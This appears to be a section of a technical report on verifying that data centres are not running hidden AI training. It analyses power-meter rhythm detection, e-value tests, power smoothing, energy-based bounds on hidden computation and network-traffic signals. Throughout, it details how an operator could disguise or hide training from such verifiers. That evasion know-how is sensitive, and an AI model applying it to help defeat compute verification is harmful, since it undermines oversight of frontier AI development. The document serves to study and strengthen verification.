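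A better detector only partly overcomes the disguise. The tracker scores the single best path. A related method that adds up the evidence from all paths raised detection from 45% to 61% for one form of the disguise and from 28% to 36% for the other.

### Adding up a day's evidence

During a frontier training run, the operator has to keep the training hidden through thousands of five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from these windows using a test that the verifier can check continuously and stop at any time.

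For each window, the verifier compares the tracker's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows in which the main job is inference. To get the window's p-value, the verifier counts the simulated windows that scored at least as high, adds one, and divides the result by 5,001. A low p-value means inference would rarely produce such a high score. The lowest possible p-value is 1/5,001, which occurs when no simulated window scored as high.

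The verifier then converts each p-value into an e-value:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The running product of the e-values measures the accumulated evidence, and an alarm sounds when it passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.25 gives e = 1 and leaves the product unchanged. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. At p = 1/5001, e is about 35.4, so two such windows give a product of about 1,250, and an undisguised run could therefore set off the alarm within ten minutes.

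The test works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the main job is inference. If the claim is true, the average e-value is no more than 1, so the verifier can't expect to win. Ville's inequality then implies that the product of the e-values has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, no matter how long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the test raised three false alarms, roughly in line with that limit.

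For the form of uneven batches with the 267% learning overhead, the test flagged 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. For the form with less overhead, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The test missed the remaining 13%, and for nearly all of these the evidence wasn't growing on average, so running the test longer would not have flagged them.

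An operator who knows the detector might escape detection much more often than 13% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues chose each run's cadence at random, and the disguise that impaired learning less worked much better at some cadences than at others. Such an operator could test cadences with its own meter and use one that escapes detection. The disguise would still impair learning, which is a more dependable deterrent for this operator than the chance of being caught.

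The verifier also has to restart the test regularly. During permitted work, the product usually shrinks by about 18% in a typical window, and after a full day it would be around 10⁻²⁴. If training started then, the product would take an hour and a half to rise above 1,000 even with the strongest possible evidence, and could take days with weaker evidence. Restarting every day avoids this, but each restart adds a false alarm risk of up to 1 in 1,000, which amounts to at most about one false alarm every three years at each facility.

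The guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the chip's counters. If a pump or a background job resembled training for weeks, the evidence from it would keep multiplying. The verifier would therefore need to set the threshold using trustworthy recordings from the same building.

### Smoothing power for the grid's sake

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to absorb the whole swing in power draw. Such a battery would charge while the chips exchange gradients and discharge while they compute, so the meter would record a steady load and training would continue at full speed.

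Operators have good reasons to install such equipment. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s training together would make the load on the grid fluctuate by about 67 megawatts. If the fluctuations match a natural frequency of a generator shaft or a long transmission line, they can build up vibrations, as well-timed pushes do on a playground swing. *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), a presentation from Texas's grid operator, reports that this has already happened. By April 2026, Zhang and Rose were discussing a limit on how much the power of large computing sites may vary, in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*. *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario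 Power System*, from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, also covers periodic oscillation. A verifier can't treat smoothing as a sign of concealment if the grid operator requires it.

One method is to give the chips useless work whenever their power draw would otherwise drop. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that software of this kind completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power draw and slowed the work by less than 3%. Choukse and colleagues' software slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another version, which the company has tested on real training jobs.

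These results seem to conflict with the 100% detection rate for padding in the simulations, but the engineers judged success by whether the pulses disappeared from a graph. None of them tested a detector, and a tracker that combines hundreds of readings might still find a pulse too faint to see. Alternatively, the simulated detections may have come partly from the background runs, in which case real smoothing could disguise training better than the simulations suggest. Running the tracker on recordings from a smoothed cluster would settle the question, and the companies that operate these clusters already have suitable equipment.

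NVIDIA's newer GPUs can also keep their power draw above a set minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power, the highest the GB200 allows, raised energy use by 10.5%. Power draw could still vary by a fifth of the rated level, so this feature would weaken the rhythm without removing it.

Energy storage can smooth a facility's power draw without wasting power on useless work. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes capacitors in the rack's power supplies that hold 65 joules for each GPU. In a test during language model training, they largely eliminated variations in the power drawn from the grid and cut its peak by 30%. They are probably too small to hide a slow cadence. Leveling the load would take about 140 joules of storage per GPU if an H100's power swings by 667 watts, the estimate behind the 67 megawatts,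 and stays low for 0.3 seconds of each second. Jensen and colleagues put the useful range of NVIDIA's capacitors at 60 milliseconds or less.

Batteries can cover much longer gaps. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a filter for fast variations with a battery for slow ones. It limited changes in the power drawn from the grid to 10% of the rated level per second. At about $0.35 per watt, the parts for a rack of recent NVIDIA GPUs would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's price.

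Each charging cycle uses very little of the battery's capacity, and Jensen and colleagues predict that the battery would last between about ten and 60 years, depending on the workload. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that wear from constant charging would add to the operator's costs, but with a life this long, a battery is still far cheaper than uneven batches, which nearly double the compute needed even in their less compute-intensive form.

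### What smoothing leaves for the meter

Equipment that smooths power enough to meet grid requirements may still leave enough of the rhythm for a detector to find. The formulas in *EasyRider* imply that the prototype's battery shrinks a once-a-second swing about 63-fold. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, the original swing is about 250 watts for each accelerator, so about 4 watts would remain, which is also the size of the random noise in each meter reading. But the tracker analyses 320 readings in every 16-second frame, over which a regular swing adds up and random noise mostly cancels out. The tracker also compares the strength of each frequency with that of its neighbours, which the battery weakens by a similar factor.

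A sensitive meter might therefore still detect training behind such a battery, though power draw from pumps, fans and other equipment that the battery doesn't smooth could mask the remaining signal. An operator hiding training could also smooth its power draw more than the grid requires.

Smoothing aimed at one narrow range of frequencies may be enough. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes a battery and a supercapacitor to suppress the oscillations most dangerous to the local grid. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that removed 90% to 100% of the variation at a frequency near the middle of the search range, the detection rate fell to between 45% and 63%. Removing half of the variation made almost no difference.

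### Measuring on the other side of the battery

Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter, or a second one, between the battery and the chips, where the power still rises and falls. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery can level the load only by charging and discharging in time with the training.

This is fairly easy if one large battery serves the whole site. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that the rack is the best place for storage. Power draw rises and falls at the same time in all the racks of a training run, so a shared battery gains nothing from averaging them, and with storage in each rack, a failure in one has little effect on the building. Jensen and colleagues add that rack batteries protect the wiring inside the building and that operators can buy them gradually as they install more chips. NVIDIA's capacitors are already inside the rack's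 power supplies. If storage is in the racks, the verifier would need meters there too, which is the close access that a facility meter was supposed to make unnecessary.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 1,400 racks if each holds 72, but the verifier may not have to measure them all. All the racks in a synchronous run share a rhythm, so a meter on any one of them could reveal it. The verifier could meter a few dozen racks chosen at random and change the selection without notice. A fixed selection would be less useful because the operator could reserve those racks for inference.

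Moving the meter doesn't help if the owner smooths power with useless work or a minimum power level, because the chip itself then draws steady power. A probe on the chip's supply cable might still use faster variations in power to distinguish training from the useless work, but neither of the probe studies in the previous section tested a chip with this kind of smoothing.

Very steady power might itself be a sign of hidden training at a site that declares only inference, since customers' demand varies and inference doesn't create the swings that smoothing is meant to remove. But as NVIDIA builds smoothing into its standard racks, more operators with nothing to hide will have it too. An agreement could require operators to declare their smoothing equipment and let the verifier inspect its settings.

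### Other causes of a steady rhythm

A rhythm at the meter doesn't prove that a model is being trained. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of non-training loads with a similar cycle and gave the readings to three detectors that used more information than the tracker. All three flagged every kind of load as training at least 97% of the time.

One of the five was a program that performed every step of training and then discarded the updates. No power meter could distinguish it from training, but an operator has little reason to run it. The others could cause more trouble for honest operators. They included inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, a non-AI program that repeated the same calculation, and a fluctuation caused by a chip's own power controls. On a real A100, the fluctuation repeated about every two to three seconds whenever the load varied. Bulk jobs, such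 as running a model on thousands of test questions, may also repeat at a steady pace.

Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the rhythms that their own instruments produce and ignore signals that match them. A verifier could do the same for the equipment in each building, but it would need access to study that equipment, and an operator who saw the list could make its training run match a rhythm that the verifier ignores.

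Many sites will also have permission to fine-tune models or to run training below a legal threshold. These jobs have their own cadences, and a cadence doesn't show how many operations a run has used. The verifier would have to estimate that from the site's total energy use.

### Training with a slow or irregular rhythm

The tracker searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but real training runs can be slower. Choukse and colleagues measured intervals between power swings that ranged from a second or less to tens of seconds. Jensen and colleagues report that the largest dips in one of those recordings came about 22 seconds apart. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 6.2 seconds per training step, which is also outside the tracker's range. An operator might not need to disguise a run this slow.

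The verifier could extend the search to slower cycles, but it would need longer recordings. A 16-second frame contains 16 cycles of a once-a-second rhythm but fewer than three of a 6.2-second one. Fitting 16 of the slower cycles into each frame, with the same number of frames, would require recordings of about half an hour. That is short compared with a training run of several months, and the meter could take readings less often. The abrupt changes in power also create weaker variations at multiples of the main frequency, and the tracker might detect some of these within its present range. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test it on runs with such slow cycles.

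Ko and Zhu also had no recordings from a whole facility to test against. The training model agrees broadly with published power measurements and the experience of data-centre engineers, but they couldn't check it in detail. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the same lack of data. A recording of a single GPU is no substitute, because that GPU never waits for other chips. On one A100, the training cadence changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

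The inference model has even less support, but may be easier to improve. *LLM-PowerTrace* includes detailed power recordings of GPUs during inference, and *From Servers to Sites* shows how to combine measurements from individual servers into a whole-building profile. Either could show whether real inference ever produces a rhythm that the tracker would mistake for training.

The method also depends on chips working in sync. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one run with a very irregular cadence to represent asynchronous training, in which chips don't all wait for each other, and their three more elaborate detectors found between 47% and 100% of it. Training that rarely synchronises could produce even less of a rhythm. Asynchronous methods can make a model less accurate, but Choukse and colleagues still want developers to explore them because they would put less strain on the grid.

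## Hiding computation within a plausible energy total

Every operation takes energy, so the total on a building's meter should limit how much computing the operator can have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that this limit is loose when the operator is trying to hide work, because the operator controls how much energy each operation uses.

### The energy cost of an operation

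A chip calculates by switching tiny circuits between 0 and 1. Each switch takes an amount of energy that depends on the circuit's capacitance, which is larger for bigger circuits, and on the square of the voltage. The energy per operation is therefore roughly:

r = (share of the circuits that switch) × (capacitance per operation) × (voltage)²

Lowering a chip's clock speed without lowering its voltage doesn't change how much energy each operation uses. At half speed, the chip draws half the power for its calculations but takes twice as long.

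Engineers give r in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each uses 1 watt for them. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, each extra picojoule per operation adds 312 watts.

The operator's choice of number format has the largest effect on r. Training commonly uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16), which store values in a form of scientific notation. Chips can also use 32-bit floating-point numbers (fp32), which need larger circuits, or 8-bit whole numbers (int8), which need much smaller ones.

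The chip's energy use also depends on the data values, because a circuit that receives the same bits again doesn't have to switch. Multiplying a long series of zeros uses much less energy than multiplying varied numbers. Fetching data from distant memory uses more energy than reusing data already close to the arithmetic units. Voltage rises and falls with the clock speed, which the operator can also set.

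Kimpson and colleagues measured the first three effects on an A100. They multiplied matrices of one fixed size, so every multiplication took the same number of operations, and tested 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for int8 with zeros to 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much, for fp32 with data chosen to make as many bits as possible switch.

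| Operator's choice | Most expensive option compared with the cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Memory use | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times (estimated) |

Memory had little effect because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. The effect would be larger in programs that do less arithmetic on each number. The voltage figure is an estimate because users couldn't fix the clock speed on the computing cluster. It assumes that the voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which gives (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

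Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues also found, in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when it multiplied matrices of the same size containing different values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip was also about 4% slower on the random values that drew the most power. The difference in energy per operation was therefore about 74%, fairly close to the 88% that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

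### How much hidden work a meter cannot rule out

An employer who pays for a delivery van's fuel faces a similar problem. Suppose the van uses between 7 and 14 litres per 100 kilometres, depending on its load and how the driver handles it. A driver could make a 100-kilometre delivery gently, using 7 litres, then use another 7 litres on 100 kilometres of private trips. If the driver reports only the delivery, the fuel bill will still look normal, because the delivery alone could have used 14 litres.

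Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a perfect meter whose readings the operator can't forge. They also assume that the verifier can confirm, by methods such as re-running the work, that the declared operations took place in the declared number format, but that the operator controls everything else.

Suppose the chip performs D declared operations at an energy cost of r each and H hidden operations at a cost of c each. It also uses some overhead energy, E₀, which it would draw even without calculating. The meter records the total:

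E = rD + cH + E₀

The verifier doesn't know r or E₀ exactly, only the range in which each must lie. It can raise an alarm only if the total is more than the declared work could honestly have used, which is r_max D + E₀,max. An operator who wants to hide as much as possible runs the declared work at the lowest cost and keeps the overhead at its minimum. The energy this saves is available for hidden work:

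H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) D + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] / c

To compare chips of different sizes, Kimpson and colleagues divide the hidden operations by the chip's capacity, meaning the number of operations it could perform in the declared format if it ran at peak speed the whole time. If the declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, the energy limit becomes:

energy limit = s h + b

s = (r_max − r_min) / c

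b = ΔP / (c F)

Here ΔP is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead power, and F is the chip's peak speed in the declared format. The energy limit rises with h because more declared work gives the operator more energy to save.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work runs at peak speed, it leaves a share 1 − h of the time free. The hidden work may use a faster number format, so γ is its peak speed divided by that of the declared format:

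capacity limit = (1 − h) γ

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

β = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ]

As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so a cautious verifier has to assume the value of h at which they meet. Setting them equal gives the worst case, β*:

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

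β* = γ (s + b) / (s + γ)

### The worst case on an A100

In the main example, the operator declares fp16 work and hides int8 work. The measured energy of fp16 work ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mostly on the data.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy hidden operations add. In a ten-second period, they ran a fixed amount of fp16 work and a varying amount of int8 work, and left the chip idle for the remaining time. Total energy rose linearly with the number of int8 operations, and the slope gave the extra energy per operation. Dividing all the energy used during the int8 work by the number of operations would have given too high a figure, because the chip draws some power even when idle. The slope was 0.53 pJ per int8 operation, or 0.51 pJ after allowing for measurement error.

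The overhead range comes from recordings of the chip in five idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. An allowance of 5% for the meter widened the gap between these figures to 41.2 watts. An A100's published peak speed is 624 trillion int8 operations a second, twice its fp16 speed, so γ is 2. The formulas then give:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

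h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The operator declares that it used 42% of the chip's capacity over one second, or about 131 trillion fp16 operations. The highest and lowest energy per operation differ by 1.09 pJ, so running the declared work at the lowest energy saves about 143 joules. The overhead provides another 41 joules. At 0.51 pJ per operation, the total of 184 joules is enough for about 361 trillion hidden int8 operations, which is also how many fit into the remaining 58% of the second.

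A value of 1.16 means the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could have done in fp16 if it had done nothing else. The value can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in fp16 operations, while the hidden work uses a format that runs twice as fast.

β falls to zero when the declared work fills the chip completely, since no time is left for anything else. A verifier can't count on this, because ordinary training rarely comes close to a chip's peak speed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, found that standard software used 27% to 41% of the peak speed of between 8 and 48 H100s, so an honest developer could easily declare a share close to the worst case of 42%.

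However, a chip running at 41% of its peak speed may spend the other 59% of the time waiting for data between calculations, and hidden work can't use all of those gaps. To that extent, the capacity limit overstates how much computation the operator could hide. When Kimpson and colleagues used the speeds their own programs reached instead of the published peaks, β* fell from 1.16 to 0.91.

The 0.51 pJ figure is also generous, because it is the energy used to multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. But the range for declared work may be too narrow, since the clock speed and voltage hardly changed during the measurements. An operator free to adjust them could save more energy than the example assumes. The measurements all come from one model of GPU, and other models will use different amounts of energy.

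### A constructed schedule that passes the energy check

The formula assumes that the operator can achieve the most energy-efficient declared work, the lowest overhead and the most energy-efficient hidden work all at once. This may not be possible on a real chip, so 1.16 is an upper limit. To find a lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of ten-second runs that used almost the same energy.

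Both runs in a pair performed the same number of declared fp16 operations. The honest run used data that made these operations consume more energy, then left the chip idle. The dishonest run used data that made them consume less, and used the saved energy for int8 work. The dishonest run passed if its energy was no higher than the honest average plus three standard deviations.

| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Hidden work that passed, as a share of capacity |
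|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 15% | 29% |
| 21.6% | 41% |

In each case, the chip performed nearly twice as many hidden operations as declared ones. In the 10% case, the energy totals of the two runs differed by 0.9%.

The true worst case for this setup is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. At the 21.6% level, the formula allowed up to 0.72, but the real runs didn't reach the extreme energy use it assumes. Time also limited how much work could be hidden. Once declared work passed about 24% of capacity, the hidden work needed to match the honest run's energy would no longer fit into the ten seconds at the speeds the programs achieved. A verifier could therefore set a tighter limit by checking how long the declared work should take as well as its energy.

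The hidden operations in these runs use about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. Useful int8 operations would use more, and the lowest figure Kimpson and colleagues found was 2.53 pJ. At that figure, the energy that ran hidden operations at 41% of the chip's capacity would run useful ones at only about 9%. The experiment shows that an energy check can miss many operations, but it does not show that an operator could hide the same amount of training.

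### Restrictions that bring the bound down to 0.059

A verifier who knows more than the energy total can narrow the range of honest explanations. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much several kinds of extra knowledge would help. Each row of the table keeps all the restrictions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Change in the formula | Worst case, β* |
|---|---|---|
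| The declared work ran in fp16 | Starting point | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs, from running it again | Uncertainty in its cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles a tested int8 language-model layer | Cost of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip never returns to a cold idle state | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

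In the second row, the verifier runs the declared program with the same data on its own chips and measures the energy, so the operator can't pass off data that takes little energy to process as data that takes a lot. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the operator's hardware and the verifier's. Measurements from four A100s of the same type agreed to within 2–3%, and the assumed gap of 0.05 pJ is a little larger than that. If the verifier had to use a different make of chip and the gap were 0.2 pJ, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

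Re-running the work also requires knowing the operator's clock speed, because the voltage depends on it. If the speed is unknown, the energy use could still differ by a factor of about 1.5, and β* stays close to 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no verifier can yet observe the clock reliably. They suggest an antenna beside the rack might measure it, since circuits give off radio waves at their switching frequency.

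The third row makes the largest relative difference. It is an assumption about what the operator wants to hide, and the verifier can't obtain it by inspection. Kimpson and colleagues got the 2.53 pJ figure by converting a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, to int8 and running it on real text. They tested two versions, and 2.53 pJ is the lower limit for the one that used less energy. Putting this figure into the formula gives a β* of about 0.40 even if the verifier re-runs none of the declared work, so the assumption alone affects β* nearly as much as re-execution does.

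Useful work could take less energy than this figure, however. The figure is higher than the 2.19 pJ that the chip used for the most energy-intensive fp16 matrix multiplication, so other tasks, such as converting between formats and moving data, probably used much of the energy. An operator could lower the figure by writing more efficient software. If it fell to 1.5 pJ, the bound in the third row would rise from 0.071 to about 0.12. The test also covered only the forward pass, and nobody has yet measured the extra energy for hidden training in the same way.

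In the last row, the chip was working throughout the period, so it could not have been cold and idle. Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If a trustworthy sensor reported the overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030.

These differences can determine whether hidden computation could exceed a legal threshold. Running at peak speed for a year, 10,000 A100s could perform about 10^26 fp16 operations. If the same bound applied to every chip, a β* of 1.16 would allow about 1.1 × 10^26 hidden operations, while 0.059 would allow about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 100,000 chips, even the tightest bound would allow 6 × 10^25. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the formula to a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to spread the declared work across chips. A building's meter also records cooling and losses in power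 equipment, which would widen the overhead range.

### Whether int8 is useful for training

The worst case depends heavily on the operator hiding int8 work. If hidden work has to be in fp16, each operation uses at least 0.76 pJ and γ falls from 2 to 1, so β* falls from 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider fp16 a reasonable assumption for training a frontier model, because they don't think int8 is viable for that.

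Two other studies cast doubt on this assumption. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using int8 for most of the matrix multiplication in both the forward and backward passes. The software ran about 1.8 times as fast in int8 as in 16-bit. The model learned, but its loss, a measure of prediction error, ended about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit model trained on the same data, which means it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

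This penalty is substantial, because the int8 model needed eight times as much data (400 billion tokens rather than 50 billion) to reduce its loss on text kept out of training by the same 0.2. An operator using this method would save energy on each operation but might need far more operations to get an equally good model.

In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided nearly all of the loss in quality by giving every block of 32 numbers its own scaling factor, so that one unusually large value didn't reduce the precision of thousands of others. When they trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, the final loss was only 0.002 to 0.003 higher than with 16-bit training, and average scores on six reasoning tests were almost the same.

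However, older chips such as the A100 don't support this block scaling in hardware. Software has to apply the scaling factors in extra steps that take time and energy, so the 0.51 pJ figure and the doubled speed would not apply to them. Chen and colleagues modeled a possible chip and estimated that int8 circuits with block scaling would use 37% less energy than similar 8-bit floating-point circuits. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips have hardware for block-scaled 8-bit floating-point numbers. In the same experiments, that format's loss was within about 0.004 of the 16-bit loss.

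Hidden training on newer chips could therefore use an 8-bit format with little loss of quality, at least for models of this size. A verifier of these chips shouldn't assume that hidden training runs at 16-bit speed. It would also need new energy measurements, because the formula's figures are all for the A100. Developers have other uses for 8-bit operations, such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

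### Two views of energy as a constraint

Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic. They call energy a fundamental constraint because training requires a backward pass, and the operator can only move the energy use of that pass around or train less. They expect energy to become more important for detection as operators learn to hide other signs. They cite Patel and colleagues' (2023) study of Microsoft's data centres, which found that training used more power than inference.

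The measurements from Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the operator's other choices could nearly cancel out the threefold difference in operations between training and inference. Even with a fixed number format, data values, memory use and voltage could together change the energy per operation by a factor of about 2.9. In principle, inference at high voltage with data values that take more energy to process could use almost as much energy as training at low voltage with values that take less.

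But an operator can't train a useful model on zeros. In the A100 tests, random numbers and values typical of a neural network used about as much energy as data designed to maximize energy use. Real training is therefore likely to be near the top of the energy range for its format, and the operator can do little to reduce its energy use by choosing different data. In the worst case, most of the energy savings come from the declared work, which can use little energy and produce nothing useful if nobody checks what data it used.

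Both views can therefore be right. Training unavoidably uses energy, but if the verifier doesn't know how much energy the chip's other work should have used, the operator can hide the training by attributing its energy to that other work. A cloud provider has this problem if it sees a customer's total energy use but not the declared program or its data.

Energy measurements are also more useful for enforcing some rules than others. If an agreement requires chips to be switched off, a high reading is clear evidence of a violation, because no declared work explains it. If the agreement limits only training and allows a busy inference service, the chip owner could hide training within the large amount of energy that inference legitimately uses.

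### Estimating a run's size from power readings

A researcher working alone has tried to estimate the number of operations in a training run without any declaration from the operator. The first version of the method ran on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with a GPU. The researcher calibrated it on 14 training jobs, used it to estimate the size of seven others, and repeated this with 200 divisions of the same 21 jobs. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions at least one estimate was off by more than 10%.

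The second version used two NVIDIA V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU, connected by NVLink. The researcher ran 88 short training jobs ten times each, using models of different shapes and random tokens instead of real text. Two-thirds of the jobs served for calibration and the rest for testing. In its simplest form, the estimator works like this:

operations ≈ (energy above idle − overhead power × running time) / energy per operation

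The researcher derived the overhead and the energy per operation from the calibration jobs, whose exact sizes were known. This version had a median error of 12.9%. Adding readings of memory activity and NVLink traffic raised the error slightly, to 15.1%. A small neural network that combined all the readings did best, with a median error of 10.4%.

The researcher then tried five disguises, none of which could use more than twice the normal GPU time.

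| Disguise | Result |
|---|---|
| Pauses during the run | The monitor recorded one job as four |
| Very short pauses after each step | The monitor still recorded one job |
| Unusually large or small batches | Large errors at the extremes |
| Unusual arrangement of the model's attention layers | Large errors at the extremes |
| Limiting the GPUs' power | No effect on the error |

The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. With an underestimate that large, a run of nearly 1.7 × 10^25 operations would appear to fall below the EU threshold of 10^25. The neural network was the most accurate version on undisguised jobs but also the easiest to fool, probably because it had learned patterns that held only for ordinary training settings.

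Pauses worked because the monitor recorded a job as finished when the GPUs went idle. The estimate for each of the four parts could still be accurate, but none would show the size of the whole run. A verifier could avoid this by adding up all the energy used over several months, although the total would include any unrelated jobs on the same chips.

Limiting the power probably failed because the job took longer, so the total energy changed less than the power did. A tighter limit usually lowers the voltage too, so it should probably still have saved some energy, but the researcher found no change at any of the limits tested. Repeating the test on newer GPUs would be worthwhile before concluding that this method never works.

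The batch sizes and attention layers that caused large errors may also be bad for learning. The jobs were short and used random tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real model trained in this way would reach the same quality. If the model needed much more data, the extra operations might cancel out the benefit of the lower estimate.

The 41% error is not an upper limit on what an operator could hide. The researcher ran every job in fp16 and didn't try other number formats, adding declared work that uses little energy, or choosing data to reduce the energy per operation. The same person designed both the estimator and the disguises. The power readings came from NVIDIA's own sensors, which an owner might be able to forge.

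## Reducing and padding traffic between chips

A verifier can't use energy readings to tell training from a chip's other work. But chips that train one model together have to exchange data, and a verifier can measure that exchange on the cables between them. An operator can respond by training with fewer exchanges or by hiding them among other traffic.

### What the network carries

In a large training run, each group of chips that holds a complete copy of the model is called a replica, and the replicas synchronise their gradients at every step. Keysight's *Iteration-Based Collective Communication Benchmarking for AI Fabrics* describes one burst of traffic per step, with a gap while the chips compute. The bursts are also very similar in size, because the model has the same number of gradients at every step.

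Inference sends much less data across the edge of a cluster. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a pod (a closely connected group) of 256 recent NVIDIA GPUs produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Chat services usually wrap each token in about 250 bytes of formatting, so the pod sends about 96 megabytes a second. At two bytes per token, it would send less than 1 megabyte a second.

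Traffic within a pod can be heavy even during inference, because chips that share one large model exchange intermediate results for every token. Some services also process prompts on one set of chips and generate answers on another, so they must copy the record of each conversation between the two sets. A verifier therefore learns more from the links between pods, since pods training the same model have to exchange data, while pods serving different customers have little reason to.

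### The size of a gradient exchange

A model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion gradients. At two bytes each, the gradients total 140 gigabytes (GB) per replica, and the replicas combine them at each step.

A common method arranges the N replicas in a ring and divides the gradients into N pieces. In the first round, each replica passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 passes, each replica holds one finished piece. In the second round, the finished pieces travel around the ring in another N − 1 passes, so that every replica gets all of them. Each replica therefore sends:

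2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 GB

This comes to 245 GB with eight replicas and 276 GB with 64, and approaches 280 GB as the number of replicas grows. A well-equipped cluster can handle this easily. If each replica occupies 64 chips, and every chip has a 400-gigabit link, sending 280 GB takes less than a tenth of a second.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two servers, each with two A100s, during training and inference. In one comparison, training sent about 1 GB a second between the servers and inference about 10 KB, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. A simple detector should be enough to spot a gap this wide, unless the operator can train with much less traffic.

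### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces traffic between groups of chips. Google DeepMind researchers developed it to train models on groups with poor connections between them. Each copy of the model, or replica, trains by itself for H steps, then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The replicas average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model. All the replicas then start again from the updated model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) notes that each replica should ideally have its own cluster with fast internal links.

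Each exchange is as large as before but happens only once every H steps, which divides average traffic by H. With eight replicas, *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) matched the performance of ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes: the replicas exchange a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, keep training while the data is in transit, and send each number in four bits. The table applies the published savings to the 70-billion-weight example.

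| Steps between exchanges (H) | Published result | Average sent per replica per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | Baseline | 280 GB |
| 30 | Loss of 2.48, against 2.49 for ordinary training | 9.3 GB |
| 100, with four-bit numbers | Loss of 2.45, the same as ordinary training | 0.7 GB |
| 500 | Performance equal to ordinary training | 0.56 GB |

The middle two results come from models with 1 billion weights. The four-bit model scored slightly better than the ordinary one on two reasoning tests and about two percentage points worse on a third. Douillard and colleagues also found a slightly higher loss at H = 100 for their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Their largest model had 4 billion weights, and most of their tests used only two replicas. They call scaling to more replicas the most pressing open question.

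DiLoCo adds little overhead for the operator. It needs about 66% more memory than ordinary training, but the operator can keep most of the extra data in the host computer's cheaper memory. Douillard and colleagues estimate that on a link of 1 gigabit a second, a job that needs 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth would take 8.75 hours with streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with ordinary training.

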